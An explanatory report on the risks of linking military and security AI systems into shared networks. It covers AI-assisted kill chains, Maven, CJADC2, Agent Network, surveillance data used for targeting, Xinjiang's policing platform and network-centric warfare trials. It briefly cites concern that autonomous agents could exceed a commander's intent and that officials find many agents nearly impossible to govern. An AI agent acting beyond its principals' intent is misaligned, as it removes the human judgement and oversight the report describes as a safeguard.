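# Risks of joining military and security AI into one networked system

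## What it means to join military systems into one network

Military networking links sensors, databases, command posts and weapons so that units can act on information they did not gather themselves. Armed forces and security services now add AI models to these networks to detect objects in images, merge reports from different sensors and propose what to do next. These systems are meant to help forces act faster and at greater distances. For example, a gun crew can fire at something that only a satellite has detected, and a headquarters can compare the weapons within range before choosing one.

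All of this serves command and control (C2), meaning the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders understand a situation, decide and direct forces. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), defines C2 more narrowly as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Targeting, one of several C2 activities, consists of selecting targets, ranking them and matching a response to each.

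Joining these systems raises two main questions. The first is the scale of failure, or whether an error that would once have misled a single crew can now mislead a whole force. The second is human control, which is meaningful when a person has the information, time, authority and ability to change the outcome. In a fast network, a person may lack any of these even when they give the final approval.

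### One detection, from sensor to damage assessment

The steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result make up a kill chain. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters built for rapid deployment, has rehearsed a networked kill chain since 2020 in exercises named Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill of the corps said the original idea was to take in data, let AI find possible targets, and pass them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). The corps does this with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that combines data and supports targeting and command. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the corps, set out the sequence in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

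Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle that may be a missile launcher. A computer-vision model searches the image and marks the vehicle. The staff share both the image and the model, so everyone who acts on the mark relies on the same training and list of recognisable objects. Other sensors may also have detected the vehicle. An aircraft's radar, for instance, can produce a track, which is a networked record of one detected object's position, movement and identity.

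A data link, such as the military radio network Link 16, carries the track to other units. These links exchange processed reports in near-real time, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014), a manual for the officers who run them. When several units track the same object, rules on reporting responsibility and algorithms that match reports to objects determine which unit reports it. The other units receive the report without the radar returns behind it, and its accuracy depends on a sensor they do not control. *Common Message Sets Across Data Links*, a research project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, starts from the premise that a track may also lose most of its properties when it moves to another link, leaving it without the fidelity that a weapon needs.

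Fusion software then merges the reports. It must determine whether the vehicle in the image and the radar contact are the same object, and the units then share the result. To supervise this, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assign a "joint track data coordinator", who finds conflicts between tracks and helps resolve them. Such conflicts can be dangerous. *Navy Interoperability*, from the US defence research organisation CNA, describes a destroyer, a radar plane and a fighter that exchange data on the same incoming jet but each display its location, path or identity differently.

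The merged reports appear on the common operating picture, a shared display of who and what is where, which many units use to decide how to act. In the corps, the whole staff receives a map layer of detections in real time, so the artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts see the same marks. Maven can restrict other data by role and clearance. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains that this feature helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise.

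The next step is the recommendation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "AI-enabled decision support systems" for software that applies AI tools to ingest, generate, share and act upon information. In the corps's procedure, staff first check each detection against a list of valuable targets, standards for selecting them and guidance on attacking them, all of which the commander has approved in advance. Target Workbench, a part of Maven, then holds the detections in order of priority. Newer tools also draft the options. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one that relies on AI agents, which are models with tools and memory that pursue a task over many steps. The staff now share a ranking, and they may never reconsider an option near the bottom of it.

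Maven carries the request for permission to strike a target up the chain of command and brings back the commander's decision. If the commander approves, the target's coordinates and the assignment to strike it go to a weapon. In January 2023 the corps tried two routes. It sent targets to the fire-control software of an artillery brigade at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and the brigade fired live rounds. It also published a track through an air operations centre to a B-52 bomber, which dropped live bombs at Fort Liberty in North Carolina.

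Finally, analysts assess the damage and store their findings in the same system, where the next planner consults them before ordering a second strike. Analysts also help improve the model by accepting or rejecting its detections. The process is therefore a loop, and an error recorded at the last step can become an input to the first.

The attraction is doing the same work with far fewer people. Probasco reports that in exercises the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Because only the older cell was working in a war, the comparison is better evidence about staff work than about results in combat.

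### Interoperability and integration

Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to exchange data and act on it. Integration goes further by making the systems depend on shared data, models, tasking or authority. The two words are often used as synonyms, but Soares and Amaral, in *Reflections on the Concept of Interoperability in Information Systems*, distinguish them by what happens when a part changes or leaves. Interoperable parts stay autonomous, so an owner can swap one for another of similar specification and the whole works as before. Integrated parts need each other to function, so the whole may lose some of its abilities when one is replaced. Integration therefore requires interoperability, but not the reverse. Soares and Amaral also cite earlier work on business software that found that separating integrated systems can be harder and riskier than joining them was.

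Military usage is looser. The U.S. Army (2018) adopts an allied definition of interoperability as the ability to act together "coherently, effectively and efficiently" towards common objectives, and it grades partners on a scale. Forces at the bottom communicate only at national level. "De-conflicted" forces coexist without interacting, "compatible" ones interact in the same area with complementary methods, and "integrated" ones have a network, a common operating picture and joint planning. Integration here is just the highest grade of interoperability. The scale measures how well forces cooperate, but not how a force would fare if its partner's network went down, which matters more for risk.

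Much American command work falls short of either. GAO describes a practice known as the "swivel chair", in which data from several systems reaches an operations centre on several displays and analysts retype it into another system. The US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, has good reason to want to end this practice, which is slow and keeps analytic software away from the data. But the analyst also stands between the systems and may notice an absurd position before copying it. An automatic feed removes that chance to catch errors unless its designers add another check.

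### Four degrees of joining

Forces can share data, models and software, tasking, or the authority to act. Each brings a different kind of dependence.

Sharing data is the mildest way to join military systems. A ship that receives a track from an aircraft can follow objects beyond the range of its own radar, but it is also exposed to the aircraft's mistakes. The ship still has its own radar and software, so it can check reports that fall within its range, and if the link fails it can go back to using its radar alone.

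Units that share models and software depend on each other's tools even if they never exchange a message. Two headquarters that use the same recognition model have the same blind spots, so a second opinion from one is less useful to the other than it seems. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that developers were able to improve it quickly. When units share a model, such a repair reaches every user, as the weakness did. This kind of sharing is increasing in the United States. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. How much independence was lost depends on whether the users kept any other way of doing the work.

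Shared tasking means that one process assigns jobs, such as where a sensor looks or which battery fires. If two missile batteries face two aircraft without coordination, they may both fire at the nearer one and let the other through. A central allocator prevents this by giving each battery its own target. But if the fusion software has merged the two aircraft into one track, the allocator assigns one battery and holds the other's fire, and this coordination lets the second aircraft through. Each battery relies on the allocator to decide when it holds fire as well as what it shoots at.

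Shared authority means that a decision at one point in the network allows or causes units elsewhere to act without deciding for themselves. The decision may be a commander's approval, a standing rule or, in principle, the output of an AI agent. A unit that once had to give its own approval now depends on someone else's judgement and loses its own chance to refuse, which was a safeguard. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that commercial designs driven mainly by autonomous agents do not suit military command, because an agent that acts unexpectedly can exceed the commander's intent. They prefer AI that assists people and leaves authority with them. US commanders say their policy is the same. In a March 2026 post quoted by CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and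 when, while AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds.

The four do not always build on one another. Two air forces could buy the same recognition model without ever sharing tracking data. A force can also share data widely and leave every decision to fire with the local crew. Calling a system "networked" is therefore little indication of how dependent its parts have become.

### Systems of systems

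A "system of systems" is the engineering term for a set of systems that are run and developed independently but produce a joint result. The term was used loosely for almost any large system until *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposed two tests. The components must have operational independence, meaning that each can still do useful work alone if the whole is taken apart. They must also have managerial independence, meaning that separate owners acquire them and actually run them, at least partly for their own purposes.

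A missile fails both tests, since its motor, body and sensor are useless apart. An air defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres passes if those elements can and do operate on their own. The same network would fail if a single authority bought and ran all of it and removed the redundancy that let the elements work alone. It would then be what Maier calls a monolithic system. The distinction does not depend on size, complexity or distance, so a network spread over hundreds of square miles can be monolithic, and independently developed systems aboard one ship can form a system of systems.

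Maier argues that a monolithic system should cost less for any single purpose, because independent components duplicate one another's abilities. Anyone looking for savings in a defence network will be tempted to cut that duplication, but it also keeps the components working after a break in the network. Because the components' owners make their own choices, the central designer controls little beyond the interfaces, the standards by which the components communicate. Maier traces many troubled projects to developers who overestimated their control over the whole system. Joint effects also arise at the interfaces, including emergent behaviour, which comes from interactions between components and which nobody can find by examining each component separately.

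### Tight and loose coupling

How far a fault spreads depends partly on coupling. A link between two parts is tight when it leaves little time or slack to stop a fault in one from affecting the other, and loose when it leaves plenty. A traditional telephone call is tightly coupled because it needs an unbroken connection from end to end, so a fault at one exchange on the route cuts it off at once. An email is loosely coupled because it travels as small packets that can take different routes, and the sending computer resends any that go missing, so the recipient notices a delay at most.

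Air defence can take either form. In Maier's closely tied version, all sensor data flows into a single picture, which a command centre uses to direct every weapon. In the distributed version, each weapon has its own sensors and fires independently, within rules of engagement set beforehand. Only the tied version can cue one weapon from another's sensor or choose the best weapon with the whole battle in view. However, it is vulnerable to a flood of information or an attack on the command centre in ways the distributed version is not. Designers of real networks try to combine the two by providing fallback modes, down to a gunner working alone with binoculars. Crews may have to switch to these modes suddenly in the middle of a fight.

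Loose coupling does not guarantee safety. Maier notes that the telephone system and the internet have both been vulnerable to failures of the whole network, and that the internet's distributed rules needed careful tuning to avoid collapse. Systems can also fail together without being coupled, as when two unlinked batteries fail on the same day because they run the same faulty software.

### A direction of travel

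No military yet runs everything as a single system. The chief American effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is a concept for connecting forces across services, domains and allies, not a single machine or programme. Six years after the effort began, GAO found that the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation and without clear goals, and it lists all three of its recommendations as open. CSET examined ammunition supply and air sortie planning and found that individual units hold much of the data an AI tool would need, often in slides and home-made spreadsheets. The Army tentatively plans to extend its new command network to the whole service by 2032, and DefenseScoop reports that GAO criticised the project for having neither a detailed schedule nor long-term cost data.

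So military systems are joined unevenly. A corps staff may share data, models and tasking within its own headquarters while a nearby supply unit still sends its figures as a slide. The risks of joining arise wherever parts have come to depend on one another, even if the whole network is unfinished.

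## How far armed forces and security services have joined their systems

The United States publishes more than most countries about joining its military systems, so most of the evidence comes from American programmes. These programmes differ considerably in how far they have joined systems. Some commands still struggle to share data with one another, while more than 100,000 people use the same Maven software.

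### CJADC2, an aim without a framework

When the Department of Defense set the goals of CJADC2 in 2019, it wanted to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. The aim now is for commanders to find and use data from any service, the intelligence agencies and allies quickly enough to act before an enemy can respond. A requirements document from October 2024 divides this aim into 12 functions, which on paper cover every degree of joining. Tracking a target as it moves between domains needs only shared data. Generating courses of action and selecting the best would involve shared tasking, and managing authorities such as the rules of engagement comes close to shared authority.

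In April 2025, GAO found piecemeal work that was mostly about data. It listed separate data-sharing projects at eight of the eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects served the common goal. The Defense Department had produced seven sets of planning documents, but none gave it a framework for steering investment or measuring progress, although it had requested over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal year 2025.

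Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from one of the department's experiments. The command's figure counts targets and does not measure accuracy. In another case, the department linked two large data systems so that planners could see at once whether supplies would support a proposed operation. Planners had previously combined the two sets of information by hand in documents and slides. News of these successes did not spread widely, and GAO warned that other units might spend time on problems that someone had already solved.

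Classification was among the worst obstacles. Officials described a database that is critical to cooperation with Australia and the United Kingdom but carries a label forbidding release to any foreigner. Such a label can be hard to change once applied, even if it was too strict to begin with. Missing agreements between allies are another obstacle. Even if the United States has agreements with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put them in the same data-sharing environment unless they also have an agreement with each other. The intelligence agencies also often do not share their data with the wider department at all.

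The officials GAO interviewed knew of no one working on over-classification or several other critical challenges, and the leaders of CJADC2 said these were outside their remit. The situation has not become much clearer since. In August 2026, a Pentagon official did not directly answer a question about how far integration had progressed across the commands, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

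This slow progress limits one risk of joining systems, because data that cannot leave a command cannot spread errors beyond it. But GAO expects that any progress will probably come from joining separate efforts after the fact, and unplanned connections are harder to test. The Air Force's battle network, for example, integrates roughly 50 programmes. Its new head told staff that "we influence more than we own", according to *C3BM welcomes Williams, bids farewell to Voorheis*, an article from AFLCMC, the service's acquisition centre. Maier described this position, in which a central designer controls little beyond the interfaces.

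### The Army's new network

Next Generation Command and Control is the U.S. Army's plan to give its units the same data through new radios, computers and software. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) divides it into four layers. The transport layer moves information between users, the infrastructure layer stores and processes it, the data layer gives applications a shared source of data, and the application layer holds the tools soldiers see, including the common operating picture.

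The Army requested about $3.3 billion for this work in fiscal year 2026. Nearly 90 per cent was for transport and infrastructure, and only $140 million, or about 4 per cent, was for the data layer. Every application draws on the data layer, yet it is one of the cheapest parts of the system, so spending on a part is a poor guide to how much the rest of the system depends on it.

The tentative 2032 goal covers 11 divisions and four corps, but when GAO reported in August 2026, the Army's schedules ran only to the end of fiscal year 2027. The Army estimates that a full set for one division, the 4th Infantry Division, costs over $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the four corps or years of upkeep. This estimate is rough because an armoured division will probably cost more than an airborne one. GAO criticises the Army for not having calculated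 the total cost.

The department agreed with GAO's recommendations but maintained that the Army had already dealt with much of the problem. According to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*, the department cited cost projections up to 2032 and a schedule naming the units that will receive at least the transport and infrastructure layers. The Army had just tested the network in the Mojave desert, where the heat caused problems for some of the hardware. One general whose unit took part called the network "ready, but not done".

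At first, two companies supplied different prototypes for the project: Anduril, a defence technology company, equipped the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin equipped the 25th. Army officials told GAO that all units should have the same data capabilities even if they chose different software. In June 2026, however, the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software to carry data, applications and AI models as it extends the network (DefenseScoop, 2026). This moves the project from shared data towards shared models and software, which means units would also share their weaknesses. By the summer of 2026, only the two test divisions, a small part of the Army, had the network, and I Corps was next in line.

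### Maven's growth

Maven has spread much faster, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The war with Iran that began in February drove much of the demand. From 1 October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts. A source quoted in Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, expected this to open the unclassified, secret and top secret versions to the whole service.

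Spending on Maven has grown with the number of users. Palantir's first contract for the platform, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later the department raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, and for fiscal year 2027 it requested more than $1.5 billion to widen access. All the combatant commands now use Maven. It has replaced several older analysis systems and is expanding beyond targeting. According to Croxton, the department is adding data on supply chains, force readiness and budgets.

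In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. In his memo, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Feinberg promised stable funding, rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability". It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the change was mainly a signal to the services to organise training and maintenance, and that Maven had grown so quickly partly because it had so little structure. If she is right, Maven is getting the controls that normally come with a large programme only after the armed forces have come to depend on it.

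Maven involves shared data, shared software and a good deal of shared tasking. In March, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, publicly demonstrated shared tasking by taking a detection through to a proposed weapon within one system. Officials insist that authority stays with commanders, but whether it continues to do so depends on policy, not technology. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official distinguished between using a platform to find targets for people to review and "doing targeting off of it". The official thought that a program of record could in theory move from the first use to the second.

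Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The figure shows that the platform supported a very large campaign, but not how many of the targets Maven found, how many a slower process would have missed, or how many were mistakes. The campaign included a strike on a school in Minab. The figure is also not evidence that AI ran the war. The same former official said viewers had drawn that conclusion from Stanley's demonstration and that it was false.

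### Agent Network

The Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026 and is developing it with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The system builds on Palantir's work and on software from Lumbra, which makes tools for coordinating AI agents. According to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department also says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

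If the department's description is accurate, this is shared tasking without shared authority. The agents still influence the decision by what they leave off the list, and the same omissions may now affect three commands. The department's press release promises testing, operational evaluation and oversight, but it doesn't show how the agents behave.

Many offices and teams are starting to deploy their own agents outside Agent Network, a defence intelligence security official told Defense One in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The official was enthusiastic about the opportunities but said that keeping track of how every agent is performing was a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official does not work on Agent Network, so the remarks concern the department as a whole. That makes them more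 relevant to joining systems, because agents from different offices may read and write the same data without any one office having approved the combination.

### New commands and missing names

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and other robotic systems across the services. It is one of two reorganisations that autumn that affect who answers for these systems. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations". The people who use the machines would then work directly with those who buy and build them.

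The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate any authorities he already has if Congress does not provide it. The plan would put scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which makes common equipment and software more likely. The plan does not specify whether the drones will share tasking or which commander would direct them in a battle.

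The Pentagon also renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs Maven and Agent Network. It became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence". The new name does not mark any technical advance, and existing programmes continue. The office's redesigned website now names only Stanley and his deputy. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm in November who directs Maven. The Pentagon had appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury to the post that summer, but an anonymous source said she had already left it.

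Eight months after a memo promised clear accountability, outsiders could not learn who the platform's director was. This matters because when dozens of commands depend on one system, its director makes choices about updates, access and testing that no single commander can make. A vacancy or a change of director is ordinary, however, and Stanley remains publicly responsible for the office.

### NATO, Ukraine and China

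NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took about six months, which is very fast for NATO. The system gives the headquarters shared data and software but does not connect the weapons of the member states, which keep their own forces and networks. The American and NATO versions could have the same flaws even without a link between them.

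Ukrainian volunteers and soldiers began developing Delta, a digital map of the battlefield, years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the government formally adopted it in 2023. Delta combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from the field, and units can open it on an ordinary laptop or tablet. They use it mainly to share data, but also to plan and coordinate their work. Many brigades have their own drones and choose their own targets, so they can keep fighting if they lose the connection, though with less information. User access to the shared system is still a weak point. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that attackers were sending Delta users fake security certificate notices to install malware that stole their files.

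Much less is known about China, and most of it comes from doctrine. The US Defense Department's annual reports on the Chinese military describe "multi-domain precision warfare", a concept that Chinese forces adopted as a core idea in 2021. They would use a network of sensors, big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's system of operations, then combine forces from several services to strike them. In April 2024 China also created an Information Support Force to build and run its military networks, so the doctrine has at least shaped how its forces are organised. But how many Chinese units share tracks, or whether a missile brigade could fight without the network, cannot be judged from doctrine, which describes what an armed force wants to be able to do. An account written by a rival's defence ministry also has its own bias, so placing China on the four degrees of joining would be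 guesswork.

### Where military and domestic systems meet

Police forces, border agencies and domestic intelligence services use much of the same technology, as they also want to merge records, recognise objects and decide where to send people. In the United States, the clearest link is a shared supplier. Besides the armed forces, Palantir works for the Department of Homeland Security and the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, according to DefenseScoop. This does not mean the agencies share a database, since each has its own contract and can keep its own copy of the software, unconnected to the others. Still, when two agencies arrange their records in similar ways and use similar tools, connecting them probably requires less engineering and depends more on whether the agencies decide to do it. Technical difficulty used to delay such decisions, whether or not anyone had considered the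 law.

The US military also uses its platforms at home. Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, uses Maven and told DefenseScoop that it hoped to expand its use "in support of our homeland defense mission". Much of that mission, such as watching for missiles and aircraft, is plainly military, but other parts are less clearly so. GAO lists an AI decision-support tool at the command that is meant to help users anticipate, monitor and respond to "destabilizing activities" in its area, which includes the US mainland. The department is also extending Maven to the National Guard Bureau. Guard units usually answer to state governors and may help the police in ways that federal troops generally may not.

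Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard's latest modernisation plan includes Maven. The Coast Guard is an armed service, but it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and can stop vessels and make arrests. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law, does not restrict it in the same way. It has good reasons to want a joint picture, since a smuggler's boat and a hostile drone may cross the same water. But its crews could then use one platform for both defence and law enforcement, which are subject to different rules.

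Surveillance data can also flow the other way, into targeting. In 2020 the news site Motherboard revealed that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from ordinary phone apps. The command confirmed the purchase and said it used the data to support missions overseas. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to rate the residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The ratings drew on mass surveillance of the population and, according to the officers, helped to produce lists of people to kill. The army denied having a system that identifies militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

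China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang shows how far systems can be joined for policing alone. Human Rights Watch obtained the platform's mobile app and reported in 2019 that the platform collected records from checkpoints, cameras and officials' visits to homes, and flagged people for things as minor as using an unusual amount of electricity. The platform then sent officers instructions to investigate those people, so it assigned tasks as well as sharing data. A subsidiary of a large state-owned military contractor supplied the system. According to a Chinese government bulletin leaked to journalists, the platform flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to "education and training", their term for the internment camps.

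The government wanted mass detention, and the platform helped it act quickly on a very broad idea of suspicion. That result did not require a faulty link or a mistaken merger of records, so Xinjiang is poor evidence about accidents in joined systems. It is better evidence that joining systems removes a practical limit on abuse, because officials no longer have to gather and compare records by hand before acting on them.

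### Collected under one rule, used under another

The particular danger of moving data between these systems is that one legal standard governs its collection and another governs its use. An app may collect a phone's location history because the owner tapped a consent button. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), American police have generally needed a warrant to get a long location history from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar records from commercial brokers without one. An officer choosing military targets must follow the law of armed conflict, which requires that the person or object be a lawful target and that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive. Each rule may be reasonable in its own setting, but none settles whether location data that someone shared with a weather app is a fit basis for a strike.

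A related problem is that people choose an acceptable error rate with a particular use in mind. Suppose a security service screens a million people, of whom 1,000 are members of an armed group. Its model flags 90 per cent of the members and, by mistake, 1 per cent of everyone else. The list will contain 900 members and 9,990 other people, so only about one name in twelve is correct. That may be tolerable if a flag leads an analyst to look at a file. If the list goes to an agency that detains the people on it, or to a headquarters that bombs them, the same error rate does far more harm.

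Armed forces gather intelligence abroad without the warrants that a court at home would require, and they keep their methods secret. If they share this intelligence with domestic agencies and it leads to an arrest, the defendant may be unable to learn where it came from or challenge it.

Laws are meant to prevent these transfers by limiting who may ask for data and for what purpose. When agencies keep separate files, someone has to request the data in writing, someone else can refuse, and the letter remains as evidence. In a joined system, the limit depends on a label on the data and a setting that controls access. Labels can be lost when data moves between formats, just as a track may lose most of its properties when it passes to another data link. Perhaps more often, the restricted records stay where they are, but results derived from them are shared. If software uses protected tax records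 to calculate a risk score, the score can appear on another agency's screen without the records or any sign that the law protects them, so people using the system don't encounter the legal limit even though it is still in the statute.

Poor access control is a practical worry. In 2025 an Army technology official examined an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control and warned in a memo that "we cannot control who sees what" and that the Army could not see what users were doing. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of problems it had since addressed, and that Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Even if the Army has fixed everything, the memo shows that a network can carry data before its owners can enforce rules about that data.

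Good software can enforce legal barriers around data better than paper files did. Maven restricts access by role and clearance, for example, and a system that records every search leaves more evidence than a photocopied file. But designers usually build these controls around military classification, which keeps secrets from adversaries and protects intelligence sources. Classification does little to protect the person whom the data describes. An official with a top secret clearance may be entitled to see a record but not to use it for the purpose at hand. To enforce that difference, the software would have to check the purpose of a search as well as the identity of the searcher, and an independent body would have to examine the logs.

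### The failure to share before September 2001

Barriers to sharing information between agencies have also led to deaths. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the CIA knew in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, held a US visa. By March it knew that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The US government did not put either man on its watchlist until late August 2001. When an FBI agent in New York then asked to join the search for Mihdhar, an analyst told him that the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations forbade it. Less than two weeks later, both men helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

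The September 11 attacks are an important argument against keeping agencies' data apart. A shared watchlist, a modest form of joining, might have led the authorities to two of the hijackers while they were living in California under their own names. The 9/11 Commission therefore urged agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". GAO has found that intelligence agencies often withhold data from the rest of the defence establishment, which suggests that the "need to know" culture is still strong.

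The details support a narrower conclusion than the slogan, though. The commission found that the analyst had misunderstood the rules, which would have allowed the agent to take part. Better knowledge of the law would have helped as much as a new database. The agencies needed to exchange two names, a visa and a flight, all concerning men whom the CIA already suspected. That is a strong case for sharing data on known suspects, but it does not require a system that scores a whole population or lets a military headquarters search police records for purposes that no legislature has approved. The commission asked for privacy guidelines and a board to oversee them alongside the extra sharing.

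## The case for networked forces and what network-centric warfare showed

The American armed forces have tried to join their systems before, in the late 1990s and 2000s, under the name network-centric warfare. The long record of that effort includes air combat trials, a war, a notorious exercise and an expensive cancelled programme. Nearly all of this came before AI was much use on a battlefield, so it shows what linking forces can do without AI.

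### Four premises

Cebrowski and Garstka (1998), in *Network Centric Warfare*, an article for a naval magazine, brought the idea to a wide audience. Garstka then expanded it into a book of the same name with two colleagues. Alberts, Garstka and Stein, in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), describe a force that links its sensors, decision makers and weapons in order to turn better information into greater combat power. The theory makes four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

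1. Units in a well-networked force share more information.
2. Sharing improves the information each unit has and gives the units a common awareness of the situation.
3. Common awareness lets units coordinate with one another without waiting for orders, which the theory calls self-synchronisation, and lets commanders decide faster.
4. Coordination and speed greatly increase what the force can achieve.

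A force has limited time to complete the kill chain, and a fighter pilot working alone can complete it only where the aircraft's sensor and weapon ranges overlap. If a missile can fly farther than the pilot can tell friend from foe, the pilot can't use the extra range. A network can make that range usable by supplying the target's identity and position from another aircraft.

Alberts and colleagues also offer a simple calculation. Suppose a planner needs one piece of information, and each organisation has a 5 per cent chance of holding it. With *n* organisations on the network, the chance that at least one holds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23 per cent for five organisations, 40 per cent for ten and 72 per cent for 25. The calculation assumes that the chances are independent and that the planner will recognise the right answer. The chance of receiving a false answer also rises with the number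 of organisations. If each has a 1 per cent chance of supplying a false but believable answer, a planner who asks 25 of them has a 22 per cent chance of receiving at least one.

The book is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Alberts and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether networking would make forces less vulnerable, and that "wiring up the battlespace and hoping for the best" could make them fight worse if doctrine, organisation and training stayed the same. Critics mostly attacked a more ambitious version of the argument. Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, objected that Cebrowski and Garstka relied on studies of companies to predict that outmatched enemies would have no choice but to submit. Companies do offer useful examples of information replacing stock and staff, but their competitors seldom try to destroy their equipment, as an enemy in war would.

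### The Link 16 trials

The best evidence for the theory comes from the air. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had the Link 16 data link with F-15s that had only voice radio. Crews flew more than 12,000 sorties as part of their regular training, in mock battles that ranged from two against two to eight against sixteen. A radar plane directed the F-15s in every battle. The opposing aircraft kept the same capabilities throughout. The results, in enemy aircraft shot down for each F-15 lost, were:

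| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

Link 16 multiplied the F-15s' kill ratio by about 2.6, both by day and at night. In daytime, F-15 losses fell from about 32 to 12 for every 100 enemy aircraft shot down.

RAND, an American research organisation, tried to explain the improvement in a 2005 case study. Over the radio, a controller could describe about three aircraft every ten seconds, and each pilot had to turn the words into a mental map. Jets move so fast that a position ten seconds old is of little use. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each of which can describe one aircraft precisely, and shows the results on a cockpit display. Pilots said this left them more time to think. Wingmen, who usually guarded the leader, could attack as well. A pilot could also chase an enemy towards other F-15s that were waiting with their radars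 off, a small-scale example of self-synchronisation.

The trials measured only the two ends of the theory's chain, the data link and the kill ratio. RAND had no data on how pilots became aware of the situation or made decisions, so it relied on formal interviews with two pilots, conversations with four others and a model of one four-against-four battle. In that model the Link 16 pilots scored 1.0 for decisions and the others 0.2, but the scores reflect a judgement about whether pilots knew enough to use certain tactics, not a record of their decisions. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which had an interest in the result, commissioned the study. Cebrowski directed the office, and Garstka was the project monitor. However, the kill ratios do not depend on RAND's model, and such a large improvement is hard to dismiss.

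The result is much harder to extend to a whole armed force. Even the largest mock battles involved only 24 fighters, and every pilot needed the same few facts: where each aircraft was, how fast it was moving and whose side it was on. RAND doubted that its method would work for less tidy information, such as a commander's intent, and noted that peacekeeping lacks the clarity of air combat. It also conceded that the method should account for whether shared information is correct, which had not mattered in this case. It would matter in a larger network, because many more pairs of units might disagree about a track. The five aircraft that shared tracks in RAND's model, four fighters and the radar plane, form 10 pairs, while a thousand units form almost half a million.

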